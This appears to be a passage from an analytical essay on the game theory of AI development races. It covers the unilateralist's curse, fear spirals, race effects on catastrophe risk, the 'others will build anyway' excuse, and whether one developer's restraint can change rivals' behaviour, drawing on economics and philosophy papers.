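The assumption that rivals decide independently matters more. If all four are companies in one country and a law would bind them all, the developer needs only 44% confidence that the law will pass and hold. If the law covers three of them and the fourth is abroad, the developer needs 67% confidence in the law and 67% confidence that the foreign rival will refrain. So a domestic law makes restraint easier to justify even if it doesn't bind foreign competitors.

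### The most optimistic developer decides

When most developers refrain and one builds, the builder will usually be the one that thinks building is safest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue more generally that if any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement, the group will take harmful actions too often, even if everyone means well. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

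In one model, each person wants to act only if the action would do good overall, but each estimate of its value contains a random error. Because any one person can act alone, the highest estimate determines whether the action happens, even though the average estimate may be quite accurate. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. One person would wrongly judge the action to be good about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and about 82% with ten.

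A person can correct for this without talking to anyone. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth, so experienced bidders offer less than their own estimate. Someone about to act alone should similarly estimate the action's value given that everyone else has decided against it. If the true values of possible actions also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. A developer who puts the risk of AI just below the 10% crossover, when everyone else puts it above, therefore has a reason to doubt its estimate before it builds.

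Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing data and reasoning, deferring to existing laws and customs, or holding a majority vote among those able to act. A vote tends to reflect the middle estimate rather than the highest one. They point to the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues also note that people who think a project is harmful tend not to acquire the means to carry it out. A vote among AI developers might therefore be less useful, because it may leave out many of the people who think nobody should build advanced AI.

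The model only partly fits AI. It assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it, but companies that say it is better to have careful developers at the frontier reject this. It also assumes that people act for the common good, but developers want profit and prestige too, and states want security. These motives can lead a developer to build even when it has estimated the danger correctly.

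The errors must also be at least partly independent. AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they may make the same mistakes. If their errors were identical, ten developers would be no more likely than one to misjudge the danger. But comparing their assessments wouldn't help them correct those errors, since no developer would have evidence that the others lacked.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, makes an argument from history that draws on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues. They grant that mavericks and dissidents have produced much of what people now regard as progress, and that it isn't clear the principle they propose would have improved matters. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, so that a bias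 towards acting alone did some good by offsetting that deference. Neither reply shows that the bias does net harm today, but it could still be harmful in a field where one mistake could do great damage.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often contain the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on for further testing, because later stages of testing exist to catch dangers. Armstrong thinks individuals need to take more care when disasters are rare but extreme, when regulation is weak, or when the technology is new, and he says all three apply to future AI. He adds that a large technology company can give a popular product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it.

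A developer that is alone in wanting to build should ask whether it has underestimated the risk. The same reasoning can count against refusing to cooperate. If a treaty needs every state's signature, the state with the lowest opinion of it can block it for everyone. A developer that is alone in rejecting a joint pause should therefore ask whether it has judged the pause too harshly.

### How doubt spreads

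Fear can make cautious developers build too. In a common example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each might because he thinks the other is about to. Each can also see that the other has this reason, which makes shooting first more tempting. The economist Thomas Schelling set out this logic in 1960. In his formal model, each side may attack by mistake after a false alarm. Knowing this makes each side quicker to attack, which gives the other another reason to attack first.

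A developer can reason similarly about a rival's view of the risk. Suppose two developers each have a private estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and each knows only that the other's is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5% and 25%. This range and those below are made up for illustration, and the payoffs are the illustrative ones.

A developer with an estimate below 10% will build regardless of what its rival does. A quarter of the range is below 10%, so even the most trusting developer can put the chance that its rival refrains at no more than 75%. By the formula for the critical belief, a 75% chance is enough to make a developer refrain only if its own estimate is above 13%. But then developers with estimates between 10% and 13% will build as well, so the chance that a rival refrains falls to about 60%, and so on.

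| Round of reasoning | A developer builds if its estimate is below | Chance that a rival builds | Chance that a rival refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 13% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 16% | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 19% | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 27% | 100% | 0% |

By the fifth round, the cutoff is above the highest estimate anyone holds, so nobody refrains. Yet in three cases out of four, a given developer would have been willing to refrain if it had been sure its rival would too.

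If the estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 50%, a fifth of developers would build in any case. The cutoff rises from 10% to 12% and then settles near 13%, where about 26% of developers build and 74% refrain.

This group, whose estimates run from 0 to 50%, is more worried on average than the group whose estimates run from 9% to 21% (25% compared with 15%), but the number of developers just above the cutoff also matters. When the cutoff is near 13%, each extra percentage point in the chance that the rival builds raises the cutoff by about 0.15 percentage points. In the first group, only about 0.3% of developers have estimates in a band that narrow, so each round adds fewer builders than the last and the process dies out. In the second group, about 1.3% do, so each round adds more builders than the last. Only one developer in twelve in that group would build whatever the rival does, but the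 cutoff still climbs past 21% and everyone builds.

Restraint in the 0 to 50% group could also break down. If developers came to think a rival was more than 85% likely to build, the cutoff would rise until they all built. Adding rivals would have the same effect. With four rivals instead of one, and an equal chance of winning for everyone who builds, the cutoff rises from 10% to 20%, then to 41%, and then past 50%.

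In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) prove a general result of this kind for two governments deciding whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. Each government has its own cost of building, c, which only it knows. A government that builds alone also gains μ (mu), the value of having the better weapons. One that stays unarmed while the other builds loses d, which is larger than any possible c. A government whose cost is below μ will therefore build whatever it expects the other to do, while for all others the game is a stag hunt.

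Let F(c) be the probability that a government's cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström show that both governments are certain to build if

F(c) × d ≥ c

for every possible cost c. A government with cost c that expects every government with a lower cost to build will lose at least F(c) × d on average by staying unarmed. If that is at least as much as the cost of building, it will build too, and then so will a government with a slightly higher cost. An even spread of costs always meets the condition.

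For example, suppose a government loses 10 if it is left behind, loses anything from 0 to 8 by building, with every amount equally likely, and gains only an extra 0.1 if it alone builds. Just one government in 80 would then build whatever it expected others to do. But more would build because they expect those governments to, and after about fourteen rounds of this reasoning no government refrains.

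The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that such spirals happen partly because leaders don't understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders understand the situation perfectly and build anyway. The outcome looks like a prisoner's dilemma, although almost every government would have preferred mutual restraint to building alone.

With AI, developers can set off the process just by thinking the technology is fairly safe, even if they aren't greedy or aggressive. This may make the problem harder, because a developer could convince its rivals that it means well and still leave them unsure whether it is frightened enough of the technology to stop.

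### When both developers see the same evidence

So far we have assumed that a developer's own estimate of the danger gives it no information about its rival's. In reality, both can study similar systems and read the same research, so a developer that finds AI dangerous has some reason to think its rival does too. A small amount of private doubt can still prevent restraint, even though this shared evidence seems like it should make restraint easier.

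van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied games in which the payoffs are uncertain and each of two players observes them with a small error. They found that as the error shrinks towards zero, the players have to make the choice that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk-dominant. In a game where both players face the same payoffs, this is the choice that is better for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either thing. It may differ from the payoff-dominant choice, which leads to the equilibrium that both players like best. Harsanyi and Selten at first thought that rational players would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but Harsanyi later changed his mind.

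With the illustrative payoffs, refraining is risk-dominant when the critical belief is below 50%, which happens when the risk of catastrophe is above about 18%. If the risk is between 10% and 18%, building is risk-dominant, even though both developers would be better off if neither built.

Suppose the true risk is 15% and each developer's estimate of it is off by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Both know that the risk is well above 10%, so both know that they are in a stag hunt. But a developer with an estimate of 10% or less would certainly build. One with an estimate slightly above 10% would see a nearly 50% chance that its rival's estimate was below 10%, so it would build too. The same reasoning applies to each slightly higher estimate until it passes 15%, so both developers build.

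It stops at 18%. In *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Yildiz explains the equivalent step with an example about investment. A player whose reading is exactly at the cutoff thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be above or below it. The cutoff must therefore be where a player with a 50:50 belief is indifferent between the two choices.

In the full version of the result, developers with readings above 18% would also be sure to refrain. For that to hold, some readings must be alarming enough that a developer would refrain even if it knew its rival would build. With the illustrative payoffs, no reading short of certain catastrophe is that alarming, so developers are sure to build when the risk is below 18%, but both outcomes are possible above it. Developers with high enough readings would be sure to refrain if a losing developer's AI could also cause a catastrophe, because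 the game would then become harmony at high levels of risk.

The 18% figure also does not carry over to a race between five companies that each choose among many levels of caution. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extend the theory to any number of players and actions. They find that small errors still leave a single outcome, but that it may depend on exactly how those errors are distributed.

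### What stops the spiral

When these processes stop, mutual restraint becomes possible but not certain, because the equilibrium in which everyone builds remains.

A gap between optimistic developers and the rest can stop the spiral. Suppose that a quarter of developers put the risk at 5% and the other three quarters put it at 20%. A developer in the worried group sees a 75% chance that its rival will refrain. It needs only 44%, so it refrains. Baliga and Sjöström note that an earlier model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd has no spiral for this reason. The states in it want either war or security, and if those that want war are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. In Baliga and Sjöström's own model, the spiral can stop if governments with low costs of building are rare enough.

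Close agreement about the danger has a similar effect. If everyone knows that all estimates are between 12% and 18%, no developer will build regardless of what the others do, so the process cannot start. The average estimate is 15%, the same as in the group that ran from 5% to 25%, where nobody refrained. Sharing evidence could therefore help even if it didn't raise the average estimate, provided that it brought the optimists above 10%. If it brought everyone's estimate down to 8%, they would all build.

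It can also be enough for everybody to know one developer's view. In the group from 5% to 25%, suppose it becomes public knowledge that one developer puts the risk at 20%. That developer will refrain if there is at least a 44% chance that its rival will too. The rival has a 75% chance of holding an estimate above 10%, so the first developer can refrain. The rival can count on this, and builds only if its own estimate is below 10%. Likewise, in Baliga and Sjöström's model, no spiral can occur if both sides know one side's preferences. But the developer has to convince rivals that this is its real view, and many developers have a reason to sound more worried than they are. Baliga and Sjöström show that even talk with no penalty for lying can sometimes help if determined builders are rare enough.

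Public information about the technology can work in much the same way. In a version of Yildiz's example, players have both private readings and shared information. If the shared information is precise enough compared with the private readings, more than one equilibrium is possible again. A safety assessment that both developers trust, and that each knows the other trusts, could therefore encourage restraint more than two equally accurate assessments kept private.

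Finally, fear spreads only if expecting a rival to build gives a developer more reason to build. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), which is about military conflict, finds that a side that expects aggression has more reason to be aggressive when fighting would do it little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it has more reason to back down. If a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive, as some people say, then moving first brings a large advantage and fear is more likely to spread. But if a second builder would add enough to the danger, a developer might do better to stay out even if it were sure that its rival would build.

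## If others will almost certainly build, is there still a reason not to?

Restraint is hardest to justify when a rival will build regardless of what others do. Under the illustrative payoffs, a developer facing such a rival should also build at any risk below 100%, because staying out gives up its chance of winning and makes nobody safer.

The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this result. If the risk is 20% whether one developer builds or two, a developer faces the same 20% chance of −9 either way, and its choice would be the same if the payoff were −99. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result with a model of a race to deploy AGI first. Everyone shares the disaster in this model, so it cancels out of each developer's decision, and the fear that a rival will move first determines what each developer does. Making the disaster larger therefore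 never holds developers back in the model, though many people expect that it eventually would.

Both results assume that a second builder adds nothing to the danger. If a second builder does increase the danger, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison between building and refraining, and a developer may do better to stay out of a race it cannot prevent.

### How much extra risk is too much?

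Let r be the race effect, the extra risk of catastrophe that arises because one more developer is building. If the rival alone runs a risk of p, the two together run a risk of p + r. A developer that joins expects −9(p + r), and one that stays out expects −1 − 8p. Refraining is therefore better if

r > (1 − p) / 9.

If the base risk is 20%, the break-even race effect is 8.9 percentage points. A developer should therefore stay out if having two builders would push the risk above about 29%, even though staying out makes it certain to lose. The break-even value falls slowly as the base risk rises, from 10.6 points at 5% to 5.6 points at 50%. It also hardly changes if the rival is only almost certain to build. A developer that is 95% sure the rival will build should stay out if the race effect is above 8.3 points.

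The break-even race effect depends far more on how bad a catastrophe would be. If catastrophe is worth −99, the break-even effect is only 0.8 points. Someone who thinks human extinction is that bad, compared with how good winning would be, can justify building only if they are confident that their own entry adds almost nothing to the danger. That others will build is no evidence of this.

### Where the extra risk comes from

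The race effect comes most directly from the second system. Suppose each builder's AI has an independent 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 36%, so the race effect is 16 percentage points and the developer should stay out. In general, if each system has an independent risk p, the second adds p(1 − p), which is above the break-even value whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. Papenhausen's model excludes this added risk by assuming that the first superintelligence stops any later one from doing harm. The truth could be in between, with the loser's system having some chance of getting far enough to be dangerous. At a 20% risk, refraining is better if that chance is more than about 56%.

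Competition can also make everyone go faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable.

| Companies racing | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
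|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies, so the whole 22-point rise from two companies to three comes from the companies speeding up. The figures are illustrative. He took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that three companies would move at that pace.

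Developers may also cut back on safety. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, each team chooses how careful to be, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. A team that takes less care is more likely to win, and its choice encourages the others to take less care too. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), having more teams also raises the risk, because it makes it more likely that at least one is unsafe, and the unsafe team wins the race.

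How much danger a developer adds can depend on whether it is ahead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. The risk depends on how far the more capable system exceeds the safe level. A firm that is behind therefore adds no risk by catching up. Even if the other firm races whenever it is behind, the leader may do best to advance a certain distance past the safe level and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Pausing gives up some of its lead for a better chance of survival. But the model treats both firms' systems as equally dangerous at the same level of capability, so the leader never has to worry that a more careless firm will overtake it.

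### Is being safer than the rival a good enough reason?

Anthropic says it exists because, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. A careful company may attract customers, engineers and investment that would otherwise go to a careless one, and it may finish first instead. If the careful company's system carries a 10% risk and its rival's carries 20%, with each equally likely to win, the risk when both build is 15% before any race effect. The break-even race effect then rises from 8.9 to 14.4 points.

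But most of that tolerance comes from wanting to win. Someone who cared only about avoiding a catastrophe would want the careful company to build only if this brought the total risk below 20%. A race effect of more than 5 points would cancel the benefit. A company that justifies its entry on the grounds of everyone's safety has to pass this stricter test.

Both figures depend on the company's estimate of how safe its own system is. If the system is as dangerous as the rival's, the company's own break-even value falls back to 8.9 points and the impartial one falls to zero. If the system carries a 30% risk, the company's own break-even value is 3.3 points, and its entry makes a catastrophe more likely even without a race effect.

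There are good reasons to expect this kind of mistake. The developers that go ahead tend to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A company may also base its 10% estimate on the care it would take with plenty of time, which it won't have in a race. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that nobody knows how much work aligning advanced AI will take. A developer that races leaves less time for that work, so it is betting that alignment will be fairly easy.

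### What can a developer do from the frontier?

A leading company may also gain influence over the rules. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which they will meet regularly to set safety standards. A company without a leading product would probably not have been included. But the accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Influence can offset the race effect only if the company uses it to reduce the risk, for example by slowing development or improving testing.

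People outside the companies try to influence the rules too. Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. It isn't clear whether working from inside or outside the companies has more effect, so a company can't assume that it would lose its influence by leaving the frontier.

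Safety research gives a stronger reason to be among the developers. Researchers may need powerful systems both as research assistants and as objects of study, since results from weaker systems may not carry over. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this argument and give several replies. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long with each generation of systems before the next replaces it, so they have done less safety work by the time any given capability arrives. Much of their work is also finding out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer would lose too much by holding the system back. And even a well-aligned AI would not remove the dangers of preventive war and a seizure of power.

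In Gan's model, companies also offset part of any improvement in safety by racing harder. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but the companies speed up and it falls only to 66%. Most of the benefit remains, so the result weakens but does not refute the argument for doing safety research at the frontier.

A developer can also make its rival safer without beating it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about technology to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safety researchers could do the same for AI even if their employer stayed out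 of the race, if they had access to powerful enough systems.

### How bad would it be to lose?

Aschenbrenner's case for racing rests largely on the consequences of losing. He argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He also feared superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Amodei likewise says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

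The payoff of losing did not affect whether the race was a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but it matters a great deal when the rival is certain to build, because a developer that stays out will then lose unless there is a catastrophe.

| Value of losing | Break-even race effect from a 20% base |
|---|---|
| −9 (as bad as catastrophe) | None; building is better unless it makes catastrophe certain |
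| −5 | 34.3 points |
| −1 | 8.9 points |
| 0 (neutral) | 4.2 points |

A government that agrees with Aschenbrenner can therefore build even if the race effect is very large. But an American company can't use his argument to justify racing another American company. If a win by the competitor would be roughly neutral, the company should stay out when its entry adds more than about 4 points.

One reply to Aschenbrenner is that the winner's advantage may be small. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that each step in AI capability may bring only a modest gain in power. A state thirty steps along might dominate one fifteen steps along, but not one just behind it. The advantage may also be brief, because a rival that fell behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage the leader's data centres. People generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity,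 where the highest level can withstand the best-resourced state attackers. If these possibilities halve both the value of winning and the cost of losing, the break-even race effect falls to 4.4 points.

The obvious objection is that a small lead could quickly become a large one if AI systems began to improve themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make it more likely that nobody stayed in control, and then no state would have the advantage. This is a fair reply to someone who expects the winner to be safe, but it doesn't show that the winner's lead would be small.

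Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could make AI safer, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could spend part of its lead on extra alignment work, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps of this plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence rather than go to war to stop it. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. And the American government would have to want to spend its lead on safety, but Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

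The argument from a healthy lead also gives a developer that is behind a reason not to race. If a comfortable lead lets the leader be careful, a pursuer that closes the gap makes it harder for the leader to be careful, and this is part of the pursuer's race effect. The pursuer also has less to gain by racing. If its chance of winning is 25% instead of 50%, the break-even race effect falls from 8.9 to 4.7 points.

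Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing but take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. After making their arguments, they draw up a payoff table in which a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back, while a state whose rival holds back gets 3 either way. They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but in their table it is never worse than holding back and is better when the rival races. They add that the table may understate how bad extinction would be.

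They think no rival is almost certain to build. Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, argue that China does not appear to be racing the United States to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. This evidence concerns China's current policy and can't rule out a secret programme or a later change of mind. Still, an American who calls the race inevitable needs some evidence of China's intentions beyond the fact that American companies are racing.

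### Is it an excuse that someone else would do it?

People who say that others will build anyway may also mean that they do nothing wrong by building, because the result would be the same without them. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A scientist might think that nobody should work on chemical weapons but take a job in a weapons laboratory because another scientist would take it otherwise. Glover wrote that most people are unlikely to take the excuse very seriously, but that it is very hard to dispute if we judge decisions mainly by the difference they make. Politicians use the same excuse to defend arms sales. Christensen gives the example of Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*.

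The excuse that others will do it anyway works best when someone else would fully replace the person who refuses. In the laboratory case, there is one post, and one scientist will fill it either way. A developer whose rival is certain to build is in a different position. The rival is already building, so if the developer joins, there are two builders instead of one. Others can be certain to build AI even if none of them would take this developer's place.

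An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company is much closer to the weapons scientist, since the company will probably hire the next candidate. MacAskill's *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) discusses this as a problem in choosing a career. The company's founders and the people it hires may therefore need different justifications for the same work.

A whole company might still be partly replaceable, because if it closed, its engineers could join its rivals and its investors could fund a successor. Suppose its race effect is 20 points, again from a base of 20%. It expects −3.6 if it builds and −2.6 if it stays out and nobody replaces it. If a successor would add the same 20 points, staying out is better unless the chance of a successor is above about 63%. With a race effect of 10 points, staying out has such a small advantage that a 13% chance of a successor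 is enough to make building better.

Even if another developer is certain to replace one that refrains, the replacement takes time. In Gan's model, a third company shortens the wait for the technology by almost ten months. If Amodei is right that another year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, a delay of that length is valuable even if the technology still arrives. But people would also wait longer for the benefits of AI, such as new cures.

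One person's act can also affect what other people do. Glover called such effects spirals, and course notes from Pomona College (2021) on his paper explain that they can make an act matter when it seems to make no difference. The excuse that others will build anyway can work this way. Three companies can each truthfully say that the other two will build, although this is true only because all three are building. If the rivals really would build whatever happened, one company's refusal would not stop them, but few companies have checked whether this is so.

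Some people think it is wrong to take part in a harmful project even if refusing would change nothing. Glover discusses this view as the Solzhenitsyn principle. Christensen argues that selling weapons to an oppressive regime harms its victims through what the sale expresses, even if the regime could have bought the weapons elsewhere. An AI developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and builds anyway exposes billions of people to that risk without their consent. Its rival does the same, but this doesn't obviously excuse either of them.

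An example by the philosopher Bernard Williams supports the other side. A captain will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim, a visitor, shoots one of them himself. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) sets this beside the weapons laboratory, but the scientist there claims only that refusing would make things no better, whereas nineteen more people will die if Jim refuses. A company that builds to displace a more careless one is claiming to be like Jim, and must show that its entry lowers the total risk. If its own risk is 10% and its rival's is 20%, its race effect must be below 5 points. The company also has only its own forecast of what its rival will do, whereas the story specifies what the captain will do.

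Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* observes that people mostly use this excuse when they have something to gain from the act. That doesn't make the excuse false, but AI developers can gain a great deal by building, so they have good reason to ask someone with less at stake to check their reasoning.

### What would a developer need to know?

To estimate its race effect, a developer would need to know:

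- whether a losing developer's system could cause a catastrophe
- whether its rivals would slow down or test more if they had one competitor fewer
- how much an extra month of safety work reduces the risk
- how dangerous its own system is compared with its rivals'
- who would take its place, and how soon

Outside assessors could apply the same tests to several companies' systems, which would give better evidence of relative safety than any company's opinion of itself. It is much harder to learn what rivals would have done with less competition, because nobody can observe the same race with and without one of the competitors.

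Most of the available numbers come from models, which differ even on whether more competitors raise the risk. More competitors lower it in Polborn's model but raise it in Gan's, where each company then has more rivals to take the prize from. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how a lead turns into a win, and neither assumption is based on measurements of AI companies.

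Gan's model allows a rough estimate of the race effect. When one of three racing companies almost stops its capability research, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, partly because the other two slow down. If they didn't slow down, his formulas would give a risk of about 61%, so the third company's race effect is about 14 points. With the illustrative payoffs and a one-in-three chance of winning, the break-even value is 3 points, so the company should clearly stay out. In a milder version, where the risk with all three racing is 25%, the race effect is about 6.5 points and the break-even value is about 6.3, so the two are almost equal. Both estimates depend on his assumption that each company accounts for a third of the danger, and he says he isn't estimating how much danger a real additional developer would create.

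The companies in his model still race when the risk is 75%, because they count a catastrophe only as the loss of their own business. On the illustrative scale, a catastrophe is worth about −1.7 to them instead of −9. The break-even race effect is then about 19 points, so a company races even though doing so adds 14 points to everyone's risk.

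## Can one developer's restraint change what others do?

In Gan's model, two AI companies slow down when a third leaves the race. A developer whose rivals respond this way has to forecast separately what they will do if it refrains and what they will do if it builds.

Let s be the chance that the rival refrains if the developer refrains, and t the chance that the rival refrains even if the developer builds. With the illustrative payoffs and a 20% risk of catastrophe, a developer that refrains expects −2.6(1 − s), and one that builds expects −1.8 + 0.8t. Refraining is therefore better if

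s > 0.31 × (1 + t).

If the rival is sure to build whenever the developer does, t is zero, and refraining is better when it gives at least a 31% chance that the rival will refrain too. If the rival's choice is independent, s and t are equal and the rule gives the earlier 44% threshold. The 31% threshold is lower because the developer can't be the only builder if the rival always builds when it does.

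| Risk of catastrophe | Chance of the rival's restraint needed if its choice is independent | Chance needed if it builds whenever the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No chance is enough | 68% |
| 12% | 81% | 45% |
| 20% | 44% | 31% |
| 30% | 26% | 21% |
| 50% | 11% | 10% |

A developer's influence over its rival matters most when the risk is fairly low. At a 5% risk, the two face a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer whose rival decides independently should build, whatever it expects the rival to do. But if the rival responds to its choice, the developer should refrain when doing so has a 70% chance of leading the rival to refrain too.

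Restraint can also make a rival less likely to refrain. Suppose a rival is 50% likely to refrain if the developer builds, but only 40% likely if the developer refrains, because the rival then sees an easy win. At a 20% risk, the developer expects −1.40 from building and −1.56 from refraining, so it should build. If the rival were 50% likely to refrain in either case, the developer should refrain.

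### Influence or resemblance?

Two developers may make the same choice because they think alike, without either influencing the other. Douglas Hofstadter argued in Scientific American in 1983 that this could be reason enough to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If two equally good reasoners face the same problem, they should reach the same answer, so each needs to compare only the outcome where both cooperate with the outcome where neither does. He called this superrationality. At a 5% risk, two superrational developers would both refrain, because 0 if both refrain is better than −0.45 if both build.

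Critics reply that a choice should count only for what it causes, and that whatever the rival does, the developer does better by building. If the rival refrains, for example, the developer gets 0.50 by building and 0 by refraining. Refraining might be evidence that a similar rival has also decided to refrain, but it doesn't cause that decision. Defenders answer that two nearly identical reasoners will almost never choose differently, so neither can reasonably expect to get the 0.50. Philosophers have debated this since 1969 without settling it, using Newcomb's problem, in which a very accurate predictor has filled some boxes according to what it expects a person to choose.

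Even if Hofstadter's reasoning is right, it favors refraining only when the two developers are very alike. At a 5% risk, they would have to make the same choice at least 81% of the time. When Hofstadter put a prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated, so two picked at random would have made the same choice only 56% of the time. A developer that refrains because it finds the superrational argument convincing also differs in an important way from a rival that has never considered it.

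A developer that resembles its rival can treat its own assessment of the danger as evidence about the rival's. This inference is less controversial, because the dispute is only about whether the developer should also treat its own restraint as a reason to expect restraint from others.

### Punishing a rival that speeds up

The clearest way to influence a rival is to make one's future behaviour depend on what it does now. This doesn't work if two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Both will defect in the last round, so neither can use that round to reward or punish what the other did in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. If they don't know when the game will end and care enough about the future, each can cooperate for as long as the other does, because losing all later cooperation would outweigh the gain from defecting once.

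Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI doesn't fit this picture, because it arrives once and ends the game. In the many-round version of their model, each country chooses the baseline or the accelerated pace in every round, and the chance that nobody develops AGI in a given round is fixed at n. Until AGI arrives, each country also earns something from ordinary AI in every round: C if both keep to the baseline, D if both accelerate, and F if it accelerates alone.

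Suppose both countries follow a grim trigger, which means that they keep to the baseline until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. With the same symbols as in the one-round model, neither gains by breaking ranks if

c + (C − D) × n/(1 − n) > (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + n(F − D).

The left side is a country's loss when restraint collapses, which consists of the shared harm c and the difference in earnings over all future rounds. The right side is its gain from moving first, which consists of a better chance at AGI in this round and one round of extra earnings.

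With the illustrative payoffs and a 5% risk, c is 0.45. Accelerating in a single round is worth up to 1, so a one-round game would be a prisoner's dilemma. If ordinary AI earns the same at either pace, the condition becomes 0.45 > 1 − n. Restraint can therefore last if the chance of AGI in any one round is below 45%.

A one-time prize weakens the threat of punishment because a country that abandons restraint and develops AGI before its rival responds is never punished. A round lasts as long as a rival needs to notice and respond. If that takes three months, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in that time, moving first gains only 0.1 and loses 0.45. If it takes so long that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving first, the punishment will probably come too late.

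Abraham and colleagues assume that the chance of AGI stays constant and leave the case where it changes to later work. If the chance rises as the technology advances, the threat will be weakest when AGI is closest. If two countries both know when the threat will stop working, they also have a reason to accelerate before then, just as players defect throughout a game with a known last round.

Earnings before AGI arrives can also undo restraint. When AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect to wait several rounds for it, so small differences in earnings add up. If both would earn 0.04 more per round by accelerating together than by keeping to the baseline, the grim trigger no longer deters them from accelerating. AI companies already make a lot of money from better models, so this is a serious obstacle to a long period of restraint.

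### Matching a rival's speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can respond to each other at every moment instead of once a round. Each firm moves at a speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that pauses keeps the capability it already has. The safe level of capability, or safety threshold, rises at a constant speed g, which is slower than racing.

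The hazard, or rate at which disasters arrive, is zero up to the threshold. Above it, the hazard is either constant or grows with the leader's distance from safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Systems already above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. A firm's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by a smaller proportion β for each unit of its rival's.

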